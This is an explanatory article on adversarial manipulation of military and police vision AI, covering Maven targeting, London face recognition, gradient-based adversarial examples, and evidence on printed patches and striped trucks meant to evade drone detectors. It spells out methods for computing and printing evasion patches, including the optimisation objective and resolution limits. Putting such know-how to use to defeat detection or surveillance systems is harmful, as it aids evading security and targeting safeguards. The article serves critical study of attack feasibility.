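# Adversarial manipulation of military and police AI: drones, face recognition and surveillance

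## What military and police vision systems do, and how they can be attacked

Armed forces and police use machine-learning models to find vehicles in drone video, wanted faces in crowds and number plates on roads. Adversarial manipulation means deliberately altering the input to such a model, or the data and code used to build it, so that the model misses an object, mislabels it or reports one that isn't there. Researchers have shown many ways of doing this, but it is much less clear how well they work against equipment in use. According to *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025), an announcement from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, most demonstrations were done in laboratories, where researchers controlled the data and could inspect the model, and the findings may not carry over to military operations.

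### From camera to decision

When a drone films a road, its camera records each frame as a grid of numbers, commonly with 256 brightness levels for each colour at each pixel. Software then shrinks the frame or cuts it into tiles, and rescales the numbers to a standard range. The model that analyses the result is a neural network, a long chain of simple calculations that use multipliers called weights. Developers set the weights by training the network on labelled pictures. For a stretch of road with a vehicle on it, the network might compute a score of 0.83 for "truck". The score tends to be higher when the model is right, but 0.83 often doesn't mean an 83% chance that the vehicle is a truck.

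A decision threshold determines whether the system reports a score. If the threshold is 0.70, the truck gets a box on someone's screen, but if it is 0.90, it does not. A person gets involved only after this step, to accept or reject the box and perhaps act on it. This reviewer can reject a false positive (an alarm or match where there should be none) because it appears on the screen. But a false negative (a missed target or person) never reaches the reviewer unless someone is also watching the raw video, which is the work these systems are meant to save.

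The Maven Smart System, a US military platform built by Palantir, combines the later steps in one program. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes computer-vision models that find potential targets in live satellite or drone video and mark them with a yellow box. Analysts validate the labels. A user can then select a detection, compare the aircraft or weapons within reach by time, distance and fuel, and order the strike from the same screen.

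For each video frame, a detector outputs a list of boxes, each with a class and a score, and it processes every frame independently. A tracker links these detections across frames. The most common kind predicts where each box will appear next, matches the prediction to a new detection and maintains an ID for each object, so a truck keeps the same ID after it passes behind a tree. Trackers typically fail by losing an object or swapping the IDs of two objects. Because a tracker can bridge a few missed frames, spoiling a single image usually achieves little.

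A face matcher finds a face, converts it into a template (a list of numbers that should be similar for two photographs of the same person) and measures how close that template is to each one on a watchlist. The Metropolitan Police in London compare passers-by with a watchlist of about 17,000 people, made up mostly of custody photographs, according to Reuters' *On London's streets, facial recognition tests the balance between security and liberty* (2026). An attacker who wants to avoid recognition has to make their template less similar to the stored one, while an attacker who wants to impersonate someone has to make it more similar to that person's.

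### Where the threshold sits

Suppose ten people pass a camera and four of them are on the watchlist. In this invented example, those four get similarity scores of 0.72, 0.66, 0.61 and 0.57, and the other six get 0.63, 0.58, 0.52, 0.45, 0.40 and 0.31. With the threshold at 0.60, the system raises three correct alerts and one false positive, and it misses the wanted person at 0.57. Raising the threshold to 0.64 removes the false positive but misses a second wanted person. Lowering it to 0.56 flags all four but produces two false positives. No threshold gets everyone right because the two groups' scores overlap, and only a better model or better pictures would separate them.

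Real systems show the same trade-off. Biometric Update's *Met police director says live facial recognition beats accuracy expectation*, from July 2024, reports tests of the Met's algorithm by the UK's National Physical Laboratory. The laboratory expected about one false alert per 6,000 faces at the default threshold of 0.60. It saw none at 0.64 and more at 0.58 and 0.56, where the algorithm also wrongly suggested Black people more often than others. College of Policing guidance lets the senior officer in charge of the deployment decide how many false alerts are acceptable, so the threshold is partly a policy choice about which people the police are willing to inconvenience or miss.

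The Met counted far fewer false alerts than that test would predict at a threshold of 0.60. Reuters reports ten from more than 3 million faces in the year to September 2025, whereas a rate of one in 6,000 would have produced about 500. A higher threshold would explain the gap, and a newer version of the algorithm might too. The count covers only false positives. A wanted person who scores below the threshold triggers no alert, so a successful evasion would not change the published error rate. A force can estimate such misses only by enrolling people itself and sending them past the cameras.

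### What people still decide

Maven is the largest system now in use that officials discuss openly. A Pentagon official said it had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). In October the Marine Corps opened it to every command, including the reserves, under a licence described in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026). People validate the labels, choose the target and the weapon, and give the order. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command, said of the war with Iran that humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot (TRT World, *US confirms use of 'advanced AI tools'*).

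It is unclear how much scrutiny that decision involves when targeting moves quickly. Stanley (2026), in *Written Statement for the Record*, told Congress that Maven and a companion data platform had enabled strikes on more than 13,000 targets and cut targeting timelines from days to seconds. Stanley runs the Pentagon's AI office, so his account is not independent. Harper reports that the period was 38 days, which works out to about 14 targets an hour around the clock. Because many teams work at once, this average does not show how long anyone looked at a given box. Still, critics at a Washington hearing in September 2026 warned that targeting may outpace people's ability to check it, according to Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. Arif, in a 2025 essay for The Forge, an Australian defence site, writes that keeping a human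 in the loop is among the main protections against manipulated input, but sacrifices some of the speed for which commanders bought the system.

US policy on autonomous weapons requires human judgment over the use of force, but the Congressional Research Service (2026) points out that this does not mean a human must be in the loop.

The Met runs live face recognition from vans and, more recently, from cameras on lampposts. In the van deployment that Reuters watched, the system alerted an officer inside, and colleagues on the street approached a man, questioned him briefly and let him go. People choose the watchlist and the match threshold, an operator assesses each alert, and an officer on the street decides whether to stop the person and then whether there are grounds for arrest. People make the same decisions with the lamppost cameras, but officers monitor these cameras remotely and switch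 them on only when colleagues are present, according to Computer Weekly's *Met pushes ahead with major facial-recognition expansion* (2026). A six-month pilot in Croydon scanned 470,000 faces and recorded one false alert, according to police figures in Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot*.

Biometric Update's *London police says facial recognition contributed to murder rate drop* mentions that the force uses retrospective face recognition as well as live face recognition. Retrospective software searches recorded images after an event. Investigators have time to weigh a candidate match against other evidence, unlike officers facing a moving crowd.

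### Why small changes can change the output

Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce its loss, a number that grows as the model's answers get worse. An attacker can run the same calculation the other way: hold the weights fixed and adjust the picture so that the loss rises. The gradient of the loss gives the slope for every input number, that is, how fast the loss would rise if that number alone went up a little. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, reduced this to one line:

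$$\eta = \epsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the input, $y$ its correct label, $\theta$ the weights and $J$ the loss. The change $\eta$ moves every input number by the same small amount $\epsilon$, up or down according to the slope of the loss.

A toy classifier shows that the effect of a small input change depends on its direction as well as its size. The classifier measures two features of an object, computes $s = 3x_1 - 2x_2 - 0.5$, and answers "vehicle" when $s$ is positive. For $x = (0.5,\ 0.4)$, the score is $1.5 - 0.8 - 0.5 = 0.2$, so the answer is "vehicle". To lower the score, an attacker must decrease the first feature, which has a positive weight, and increase the second, which has a negative weight. Changing each by $\epsilon = 0.05$ gives the input $(0.45,\ 0.45)$ and a score of $1.35 - 0.9 - 0.5 = -0.05$, so the answer becomes "no vehicle".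 Increasing both features by 0.05, a change of the same size, would have raised the score to 0.25 and left the answer unchanged.

With two features the trick needs a fairly large change, but an image has many thousands of features. If a linear model has $n$ inputs with weights of average size $m$, the worst-case change shifts the score by $\epsilon m n$, which grows with the number of inputs even though no single input moves by more than $\epsilon$. For example, with 40,000 pixels, weights of size 0.01 and a change of 0.004 per pixel (about one brightness level on an ordinary camera), the score moves by 1.6. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move the score by about 0.008, two hundred times less. A model can therefore work well with a noisy camera and still fail on an alteration that no one would notice.

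These results are now old, and they came from small models. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the current taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), traces adversarial examples back to linear spam filters in 2004. In 2013 two groups, led by Szegedy and Biggio, independently found gradient methods for constructing them. Goodfellow and his co-authors then introduced the shortcut described above and proposed that neural networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear models.

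Attackers can find adversarial examples by following the gradient, but why these examples exist remains partly open. One theory assumes that a network is linear near an input. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this assumption and found evidence against it, since the network's response had more bends along the adversarial direction than along a random one. Vassilev and colleagues mention another possible explanation, that models rely on features that predict the label but do not match what people perceive.

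The formula assumes that the attacker can edit the image file, but an opponent on the ground controls only the scene in front of the camera. An adversarial patch, a printed or painted pattern computed by a similar search, has to work at different distances and angles, in different lighting, and despite any distortion from the camera.

### The kinds of attack

NIST's taxonomy classifies attacks on such models by the stage at which they happen and by the attacker's aim, access and knowledge. Four kinds of attack matter most for vision systems.

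| Attack | Stage | What the attacker needs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | In use | Control over what the camera receives | A vehicle goes undetected, or a face fails to match |
| Poisoning | Training | Control over some training data, or over the model's weights | The model learns a fault, general or limited to chosen cases |
| Backdoor | Training, then use | Usually both training data and later input | The model works normally until a chosen trigger appears |
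| Model extraction (theft) | In use | The ability to send queries and see answers | The attacker learns about the model's weights or design |

Attackers have the same aims here as in ordinary computer security. Integrity attacks, such as evasion and backdoors, make the model give wrong answers. Availability attacks make it slow or useless, for example by poisoning it to ruin its overall accuracy. Model theft is a privacy attack, because NIST's use of "privacy" includes the secrecy of the model. Theft doesn't directly harm the public, but attackers can practise on a stolen model.

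A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the model and can compute the gradient exactly. Few real opponents know this much, but testers assume they do in order to learn the worst case. A black-box attacker cannot see inside the model and can at most submit inputs and observe outputs. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. That many queries are easy to send to a public web service but hard to make against a police van's cameras, because someone walking past gets no score back and learns only whether an officer comes over.

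In a transfer attack, an attacker who cannot query the target trains a substitute model, computes a white-box attack on it, and tries the same attack on the target. This often works, apparently because models trained for the same task draw similar boundaries between classes. NIST uses the term gray box for cases between white box and black box, such as when the attacker knows the architecture but not the weights. An opponent who has captured equipment or read the procurement documents may have this kind of partial knowledge.

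### Three causes of error

NIST's taxonomy leaves out mistakes that happen without an adversary. Anyone investigating a missed tank or a wrong face match has to consider those mistakes too, because the output looks the same whatever the cause.

Every model makes some errors on the kind of pictures it was trained for, for example when a truck is small, half in shadow and blurred by motion. These ordinary errors are scattered, and another frame from a slightly different angle often corrects them. When pictures are out of distribution, meaning unlike the training data, the model may keep making errors for as long as the conditions last. Stanley's testimony allows for this by proposing regional computing centres where staff would adjust models to local data, including the different equipment that forces in the Indo-Pacific would encounter. More and better data helps with both ordinary errors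 and unfamiliar input.

Attackers compute adversarial input by searching for a model's errors, so average accuracy and robustness to random noise are poor guides to how well the model will withstand it. Goodfellow and colleagues found that a network with no special training misclassified 89.4% of their adversarial images of handwritten digits. Training with random noise of comparable size left the error rate at 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the kind of noise. Training on adversarial examples reduced it to 17.9%.

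Deliberate evasion does not require a computed attack. A crew that throws a tarpaulin over a vehicle means to deceive the detector, but the model fails as it would on any covered or unfamiliar object. Vassilev and colleagues count such low-tech tricks as evasion too, and the field evidence they cite mostly points to tricks of this kind. Researchers reviewed 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain and identified 100 adversarial examples, whose makers had cropped, masked or blurred images without using optimisation. A confirmed case of evasion in the field is therefore weak evidence that computed attacks work there.

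## Printed patterns against detectors that look down from the air

Someone can try to hide a vehicle from a drone's detector by laying a printed sheet on the roof. Several research groups have computed adversarial patches for such sheets, but they disagree about whether the patches still work after printing. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in how many pixels the patch covers in the camera image and whether the researchers compared it with an ordinary sheet of the same size.

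### How researchers compute a patch

The gradient method from the previous section changes every number in one image by a tiny amount. A patch covers only a small area, so its colours can change as much as the search requires, but a single pattern has to work in every picture. The software starts with random colours and pastes the pattern into many pictures of vehicles, varying its size, angle and brightness. It runs the detector on each picture, uses the gradient to find colours that lower the score, and repeats this thousands of times. In general form, it searches for the pattern $P$ that minimises

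$$\mathbb{E}_{x,t}\big[\,S(x,\ t(P))\,\big] + a\,N(P) + b\,V(P)$$

Here $x$ is a picture, $t$ is a random change in how the patch appears, and $S$ is the detector's highest vehicle score with the patch in place. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all these pictures and changes. $N$ penalises unprintable colours, $V$ penalises fine detail, and $a$ and $b$ are the weights on these penalties. *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2021) used a formula of this kind in one of the first tests on real cars photographed from above.

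The search averages scores from different viewing positions because the attacker doesn't know where the drone will be. Suppose pattern A lowers the score to 0.10 from directly overhead but leaves it at 0.80 from an angle, while pattern B gives 0.35 and 0.40. A averages 0.45 and B averages 0.375, so the search keeps B. If the detector only reports vehicles that score above 0.50, B hides the vehicle from both positions, while A hides it only from overhead.

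A patch that must work on many vehicles is much less effective than one fitted to a single picture. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, measured the difference on a segmentation model, which labels every pixel of an image instead of drawing boxes. Patches fitted separately to each picture, with no limit on colours, erased 47% of the vehicle pixels outside the patch. A single patch computed for all the vehicles erased only 6.5%, and a printable version erased 3%. A dramatic before-and-after picture in a paper may therefore show a patch that works only on that picture.

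The penalty $N$ measures how far the colour of each point on the patch is from the nearest printable colour. Most studies use a generic list of printable colours, but Shrestha and his co-authors printed and scanned a chart of 216 colours and found that the scans were about 46% less colourful than the originals. In simulation, a patch restricted to the measured colours did worse against two of four detectors but better against three of six segmentation models, although researchers generally assume that such a restriction weakens a patch. An attacker who allows for the printer's limits from the start may therefore lose little effectiveness.

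The penalty $V$ adds up the colour differences between neighbouring points, so it is higher for speckle than for broad blotches. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, found that a patch computed without this penalty lowered the detector's average score by 33%. The reduction was about 80% with a moderate penalty and 47% with a very heavy one, which left the patch almost a single colour. These tests were digital, so printing can't explain the benefit. A more likely cause is that the software shrank every picture to 256 × 256 pixels before running the detector, and shrinking blurs speckle.

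### Why height removes fine detail

A camera pixel records the average colour of a small area of the scene. If someone paints a roof with a chequerboard whose squares are much smaller than that area, every pixel comes out grey. Shrestha and colleagues express the limit as the number of printed points, or texels, that fall within the width of one pixel:

$$\rho = \frac{R\,g}{s} = \frac{256 \times 0.056}{2.0} \approx 7.2$$

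$R$ is the number of texels along one side of the patch, $g$ is the width of ground in metres that one pixel covers, and $s$ is the patch's side length in metres. About 7.2 texels in each direction, or 51 altogether, blend into one pixel. The 2 m decal spans 2.0 / 0.056, or about 36 pixels, so the detector receives at most a 36 × 36 version of a 256 × 256 design. Each pair of light and dark stripes needs at least two pixels, so the narrowest pair that the image can show is about 11 cm wide on the roof.

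Finer printing raises $R$, but this doesn't help because the decal still spans 36 pixels, so more texels simply blend together. The attack gets harder as the camera flies higher, because $g$ grows in proportion to height. For the camera that Shrestha and colleagues simulated, $g$ is roughly the height divided by 711 when the camera points straight down. This gives the following values for a 2 m decal. The last row extends the calculation beyond the heights they simulated.

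| Height | Ground covered by one pixel | Pixels across the decal | Texels per pixel width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 2.8 cm | 71 | 3.6 |
| 40 m | 5.6 cm | 36 | 7.2 |
| 60 m | 8.4 cm | 24 | 10.8 |
| 120 m | 16.9 cm | 12 | 21.6 |

In satellite pictures with 30 cm pixels, the same decal would be fewer than seven pixels wide. It would have to be nearly 11 m across to span 36 pixels.

A longer lens can offset the effect of height. Doubling both the height and the focal length leaves the vehicle the same size in the image, although haze and camera shake may make it less clear. The height at which patches stop working therefore depends on the camera and lens. A better camera that gives the detector a clearer view of the vehicle also gives it a clearer view of the patch.

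### RAND's Jeep

Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues at RAND, an American non-profit research organisation, tested printed patches in the Californian desert for *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*. A professional drone photographer filmed a Jeep, with and without patches, from heights between ground level and 400 ft (122 m) as it drove around a property. The researchers ran three detectors on the footage, one trained on satellite images, one on aerial pictures of cars, and one on drone pictures of a Humvee. They computed the patches with full knowledge of the detectors, which is the best case for an attacker.

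Digital versions of the patches cut detection to nearly zero on all three models. The printed versions disrupted detection at low altitude but stopped working above about 100 ft (30 m), where the Jeep was too small in the image for the camera to capture the pattern clearly. Even at 100 ft the effect was modest. In the sample images, the detectors split the Jeep into two objects, which is an error but would still give an analyst boxes in the right place.

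The drop from digital to printed success may not be due only to printing and filming, because the scenery and the vehicle also changed. For the digital test, the researchers pasted patches into the pictures they had used to train the detectors. They tested the printed patches in a desert, which two of the models were not designed for, and on a Jeep, which none of them had a category for. The model trained on satellite images often labelled the Jeep a building even without a patch. A fairer comparison would have put the digital patches into the desert video as well.

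*Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), a technical paper on what appears to be the same filming, is harsher, calling the printed attacks "entirely ineffective". The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the drone filmed most of the 22 videos at 400 ft, well above the height at which the patches stopped working. The team acknowledges that some of the evaluation was qualitative and that it did not explore the possible settings systematically. All four detectors were versions of Faster R-CNN, a standard design from 2015, and none was state of the art when the paper came out.

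Zhang and colleagues also conclude that an attacker would plausibly need patches at least as large as football fields against surveillance aircraft at 25,000 ft. This seems to overstate the attacker's problem. Such aircraft carry much longer lenses than a hobby drone, and a camera that can make out a vehicle from that distance may put as many pixels on the vehicle's roof as the drone did from a few hundred feet. Their finding about wide views is more secure, because when a vehicle takes up very little of the frame, a patch on it takes up even less.

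### On the roof or around the car

Du and colleagues got better results in two scenes in Australia. They photographed a side street from the tenth floor of a building, about 40 m up, and a car park from a drone at 60 m. They printed a sheet for a car's roof, a little over a metre long, and a set of strips to lay on the ground around the car. In their example pictures, roof patches lowered the detector's scores for two parked cars from above 0.9 to 0.315 and 0.396. The strips lowered another car's score from 0.914 to 0.288. The team had set the detection threshold at 0.50, so the detector would have missed all three cars.

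Woo and Lee compared the same designs digitally and in print, using the same type of detector (YOLOv3). Digitally, the strips reduced the detector's average score by 85.51% and the roof patch by 72.59%. In print, the roof patch worked better. On the side street, cars with a roof patch kept between 20% and 34% of their normal score, while those with the strips kept 43% in one test and 75% in another. Woo and Lee suggest that the strips depend on precise placement relative to the car, while a roof patch moves with the car and stays in view.

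These percentages are the share of its detection score that a car keeps, not the share of cars missed. If a car scores 0.9 without a patch and keeps 20–34% of that score with one, it falls to between 0.18 and 0.31, and a detector with a threshold of 0.50 misses it. A car that keeps 75% still scores about 0.67 and is detected. One of the roof patches in the car park lowered the score no further than that.

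The reversal is also less clear-cut than it appears from the headline figures. Woo and Lee also measured average precision, a standard score that falls when a detector misses objects or reports false ones. The score was 56.2% without patches, 6.0% with the digital roof patch and 7.5% with the strips, so by this measure the roof patch was already slightly more effective before printing.

An unoptimised random pattern on the roof reduced average precision to 20%. On these figures, almost three-quarters of the roof patch's effect came from having some pattern there. Woo and Lee conclude that the optimised designs caused most of the effect. That fits their score measurements, in which a random pattern in the strips lowered scores by only 20.65%, but not the roof result.

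The two papers may not be independent evidence. Woo and Lee's later paper cites Du and colleagues in its table of physical results, and the scenes, heights and patch sizes match, so both papers may draw on the same measurements. Shrestha and colleagues list the later paper among studies that found a large gap between digital and printed attacks, but it only partly supports that finding, since Woo and Lee conclude that printed patches remain effective.

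### What any sticker would do

Shrestha and his co-authors made the comparison with an ordinary sticker central to their study. They rendered a simulated city and tested patches on 2,534 views of three vehicles that they had not used in computing the patches, from heights of 19 to 63 m. An attack succeeded if a model found the vehicle in the clean picture and lost it once the patch was on. For every result they then repeated the test with a size-matched control, an ordinary cargo marking with the same dimensions, and subtracted:

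$$\text{net effect} = \text{success rate of patch} - \text{success rate of control}$$

For example, a detector called FCOS lost 5.3% of vehicles under one version of the patch and 4.9% under the ordinary marking, a net effect of 0.4 percentage points. The largest net effect on any of the four detectors was 2.6 points, for YOLOv8n, which lost 6.3% of vehicles with the patch and 3.7% with the marking. The researchers had full access to only one of the detectors, RetinaNet, when they computed the patch, and the patch's net effect on that detector was at most 1.9 points.

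Segmentation models were more vulnerable. The net effect was 0.127 for SegFormer-B0 and 0.596 for another model, but the second model had found only 27% of the vehicles before the attack, so there were fewer to hide. The SegFormer-B0 results also support the argument about height. With the camera pointing almost straight down, the patch succeeded in 69% of cases between 19 and 30 m, but in under 4% between 50 and 63 m. Tilting the camera also weakened the patch, which never worked beyond 60 degrees from vertical.

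Patches can even help the model they are meant to fool. Shrestha and colleagues found that SegFormer-B0 tended to miss much of a box truck's large, featureless roof, and that almost anything placed there made the truck easier to outline. A plain grey square improved the outline in 96% of cases. The computed patch also improved it, but by less than an ordinary marking did.

For the physical test, the team stuck printed decals on two die-cast model vehicles and photographed them with and without the decal, scaling the distances to match real heights. Twenty-one pairs of photographs fell within the simulated range of heights. The detector found the vehicle in all 21 clean pictures and lost it in none of the patched ones. If the true success rate were $p$, the chance of 21 failures in a row would be $(1-p)^{21}$. This falls to 5% at

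$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/21} \approx 0.133,$$

so the researchers report 0.133 as an upper bound.

Shrestha and colleagues compare this bound with a simulated success rate of 0.121, which is just below it. At that rate, 21 failures in a row would still happen about 7% of the time, so the test did not detect transfer from simulation to print, but did not rule it out either. The bound is also somewhat too low, because the 21 pairs came from only seven camera positions, and photographs from one position tend to succeed or fail together. Counting each position as one trial would raise the bound to about 0.35. The only printed success came at a simulated height below the tested range, where patches should work best according to the theory. Shrestha and colleagues warn against using their bound for full-size vehicles outdoors, and estimate that a decisive test would need around a hundred pairs.

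### Why the studies disagree

| Test | View | Pictures used to compute the patch | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Drone, up to 122 m | The detectors' training images | Bare Jeep | Jeep split into two objects at about 30 m; no effect higher up |
| Du and colleagues | Building at 40 m, drone at 60 m | The same street and car park | Bare car | Example scores fell from above 0.9 to between 0.29 and 0.40 |
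| Shrestha and colleagues, simulation | 19–63 m | Other vehicles in the same simulated city | Ordinary marking of the same size | Detectors lost at most 2.6 percentage points more vehicles |
| Shrestha and colleagues, photographs | Scale models, equivalent to 21–49 m | The simulated city | Bare model | No losses in 21 pairs |

Height alone cannot explain why Du's patches worked and RAND's did not, since Du's cars were farther from the camera than the Jeep was when its patches failed. The teams used different cameras and lenses, so the number of pixels on the patch may explain part of the difference. A more convincing explanation is that Du's team could prepare more closely for the test. They computed their patches from 780 pictures of the side street and 500 of the car park, taken from the heights at which they later tested. RAND computed its patches from the detectors' three sets of training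 pictures, and only the Humvee set showed a desert and came from the same drone equipment as the Jeep footage. An opponent might be able to prepare as Du's team did when defending a fixed site, but not when moving in a convoy.

A patch's size relative to the vehicle matters, as well as its size in metres. Du's sheet covered much of a car's roof. In the simulation, the 2 m decal covered only about 18% of the box truck's surface and did not hide the truck.

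The missing controls make the positive results harder to interpret. Du and colleagues compared cars with patches to bare cars, so the fall in score includes any effect a plain sheet would have had by hiding the roof. That part of the fall could be large, given how much average precision Woo and Lee's random pattern removed. The cause doesn't matter to a driver who only wants to avoid detection. But if a plain sheet would produce most of the fall, the weakness is in how the detector handles covered roofs, and keeping the model secret won't fix it.

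All of these physical tests gave the attacker full knowledge of at least one detector, so differences in access to the model probably don't explain why the results differ. A real opponent without that knowledge would probably do worse, but it is unclear how much worse. In a separate digital experiment, Zhang and colleagues attacked a simple image classifier that was right 73% of the time. Their attack cut this to 8% with full knowledge of the classifier, and to 18% without knowing its design or having its training data. Secrecy helped the defender only a little in that experiment, but the attacker could alter every pixel of very small images, which no one can do with a printed sheet. Lian, Wang and colleagues (2023) also claim, in *Contextual adversarial attack against aerial detection in the physical world*, that patterns placed around a target without covering it transfer well between aerial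 detectors.

Researchers also tend to publish attacks that work. Zhang's team reproduced many published attacks but could not reproduce some, and came to suspect that researchers had cherry-picked some of their results.

Camouflage that covers the whole vehicle might overcome some of these limits, because the pattern is larger and remains visible from the side. Woo and Lee mention a 2025 method designed to cope with changes in viewpoint and lighting. But Du and colleagues noted in 2021 that earlier work on fully covered cars had relied on simulators and, at most, toy cars. A full covering is also harder to replace than a removable decal, and the crew would have to repaint or re-cover the vehicle whenever the other side updated its detector. Results from roof patches may not apply to full-surface camouflage, but it would take aerial tests on full-size vehicles to show that it works better.

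### One detection every 3.3 seconds

RAND's report makes a further argument that would apply even to an excellent patch. Video gives the detector many chances. If a patch works in 99% of frames, it fails in 1%, and at 30 frames per second the detector finds the vehicle

$$30 \times 0.01 = 0.3 \text{ times per second,}$$

or once every 3.3 seconds. Zhang and colleagues consider this enough for a clever algorithm to track the vehicle accurately. An endnote adds that the calculation assumes uncorrelated errors, meaning that failure in one frame makes failure in the next no more or less likely.

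This argument depends mostly on the assumption that errors are independent from frame to frame. If they are, and the patch works in 99% of frames, the chance that a vehicle gets through one minute of video (1,800 frames) undetected is $0.99^{1800}$, or about one in 70 million. But neighbouring frames are almost the same picture. Suppose instead that the patch works or fails for ten seconds at a time, as the drone's distance and angle change, and that it fails in 1% of these periods. It still works in 99% of frames, but a minute now contains only six separate chances of detection, so the vehicle gets through undetected with probability $0.99^6$, or 94%. Over many hours the detector still averages one detection every 3.3 seconds, but the detections come in bursts of 300, and the average wait for the first burst is over 16 minutes.

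The available results suggest that missed detections come in bursts. In RAND's footage the effect depended strongly on altitude, and in the simulation by Shrestha and colleagues success against SegFormer-B0 varied with both height and angle. Height and angle change little from one frame to the next. A drone that climbs above the patch's working range may therefore detect the vehicle in nearly every frame. The attacker does not control where the drone flies, so this is a better reason than the 3.3-second figure to doubt that a patch could hide a moving vehicle for long. Zhang and colleagues also recommend analysing each image at several scales, because a patch is unlikely to work at all of them.

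Even if errors are independent, isolated detections are hard to link into a track. The detections are on average 100 frames, or 3.3 seconds, apart. In that time a vehicle travelling at 50 km/h covers about 46 m, and there may be other traffic in between. The tracker would also have to accept single-frame detections. If the detector reported a nonexistent vehicle in 1% of frames, false positives would be as frequent as detections of the real one.

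## Paint, decoys and false signals in the field

In the war in Ukraine, the publicly documented attempts to fool machine vision use ordinary paint, old tyres and cheap decoys rather than computed patches. Photographs show Russian forces using paint and tyres this way, and several experts have explained why these might work, but no public data show an effect on hit rates.

### Striped trucks

In late May 2026, photographs of Russian army trucks painted with bold white stripes began to circulate on Telegram and X. Newdick (2026), in *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones*, identified Ural and KAMAZ heavy trucks and two patterns, fairly straight zebra stripes and leaf-like swirls. The paint covered most of the outside, including the wheels and tyres.

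*Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026), a France 24 report reposted by Modern Ghana, quotes a Russian military blogger who called the stripes an attempt to confuse the guidance systems of enemy drones. A blogger also identified the likely threat as the Hornet, a US-made attack drone that Ukraine has been using since the spring. Ukraine sends Hornets and other drones against supply vehicles up to 200 km behind the front, according to the broadcaster RFE/RL. The Hornet's operator reportedly selects an object, which software may have flagged, and the drone then flies into it. A spokesperson for Brave1, a Ukrainian government programme for military technology, said that a human always authorises the strike.

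Vesti.bg's *Тактика от 100 години*, a Bulgarian news report, offers the closest thing to a measurement, a count by the monitoring group Tochnyi of 130 strikes on Russian supply vehicles in May. The count does not separate striped trucks from plain ones, and the photographs appeared only near the end of that month.

Even a count that separated striped trucks from unstriped ones would be hard to interpret without knowing how many striped trucks were on the roads. Suppose that 5% of trucks have stripes and that drones hit 130 trucks a month. If the paint makes no difference, about 6.5 of the trucks hit will be striped, and if it halves the risk, about 3.3 will be. But even if the paint were useless, three or fewer striped trucks would be hit in about one month in nine by chance, so it would take several months of good records to tell the difference. Units that paint their trucks may also take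 other precautions, such as driving at night, and any benefit from those would look like a benefit from the paint.

### Why plain paint can confuse a detector

Geert De Cubber, a specialist in autonomous systems at Belgium's military academy, told RFE/RL that a detector learns to associate colours, patterns and textures with labels. For a Russian truck, these cues might include dark green paint and the letter Z. Stripes cover or break up some of the cues, so the score the detector gives the truck may fall below the decision threshold.

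Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, describes the striped trucks as out of distribution, meaning that they look unlike the pictures the model was trained on. The stripes therefore don't have to be designed to exploit a particular model's weights, as a computed patch is, and any model trained on similar pictures may have the same weakness. This may also explain much of the effect of the random pattern that Woo and Lee put on car roofs.

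However, the Russian crew never sees the detector's score, so it paints without knowing whether the stripes work. They may not affect a detector that relies mainly on a truck's outline. One of the bloggers France 24 quoted thought the paint was unlikely to affect modern algorithms, and added that only use in combat would settle the question.

Some Ukrainian analysts are more dismissive and compare the stripes to dazzle camouflage, the high-contrast patterns that the Royal Navy introduced in 1917 to make a ship's speed and heading harder to judge. According to UNIAN's *Камуфляж "под зебру" может обмануть украинские дроны*, they argue that dazzle worked against optical rangefinders, and only for large ships at long distances, so it makes almost no sense against machine vision. That makes dazzle a poor comparison, but it doesn't refute Humphreys's argument, because stripes that don't disguise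 a truck's speed could still be missing from the training data.

Designers also have a reason to keep such detectors narrow. De Cubber gives the example of a detector trained on military buses, which should not label school buses as military. Ukrainian drones look for targets on roads that civilians share with the Russian army, so a detector that accepted any truck in any paint would flag many civilian vehicles. But the more closely a detector is fitted to the known appearance of military trucks, the more easily new paint can make it miss one.

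The paint makes the truck much easier to see for a person watching the video. Newdick argues that it is worth using only where no Ukrainian is likely to be looking, even through a camera. Drone software could also be trained to detect the stripes, since nothing else on the battlefield looks like them. Infobae's Spanish version of an article from The Economist points out that most combat drones still have a human pilot, whom the markings would hardly fool. The paint is therefore most likely to help when software searches the road and a person sees only what the software flags. Once an operator has picked out a truck, the drone only has to follow it, and strong contrast might make that easier.

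The stripes probably do little against a thermal camera, which records the heat radiation from surfaces. That radiation depends mostly on temperature, so white and green paint look much alike if they are equally warm, and a hot engine stands out under either. Branka Marijan, a researcher at the Canadian peace institute Project Ploughshares, told France 24 that dazzle paint would offer very little protection if the drone relied mainly on thermal sensors. Ukrainian drones reportedly carry both thermal and visible-light cameras. According to the Ukrainian publication Defence Express, quoted by Vesti.bg, an operator with a thermal camera might not even notice the stripes. But sunlight warms dark paint more than white, which may leave a faint pattern, and Nick Reynolds of the London think tank RUSI says that much depends on whether the paint reduces the truck's heat signature or the crew adds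 thermal camouflage.

### Tyres on bombers

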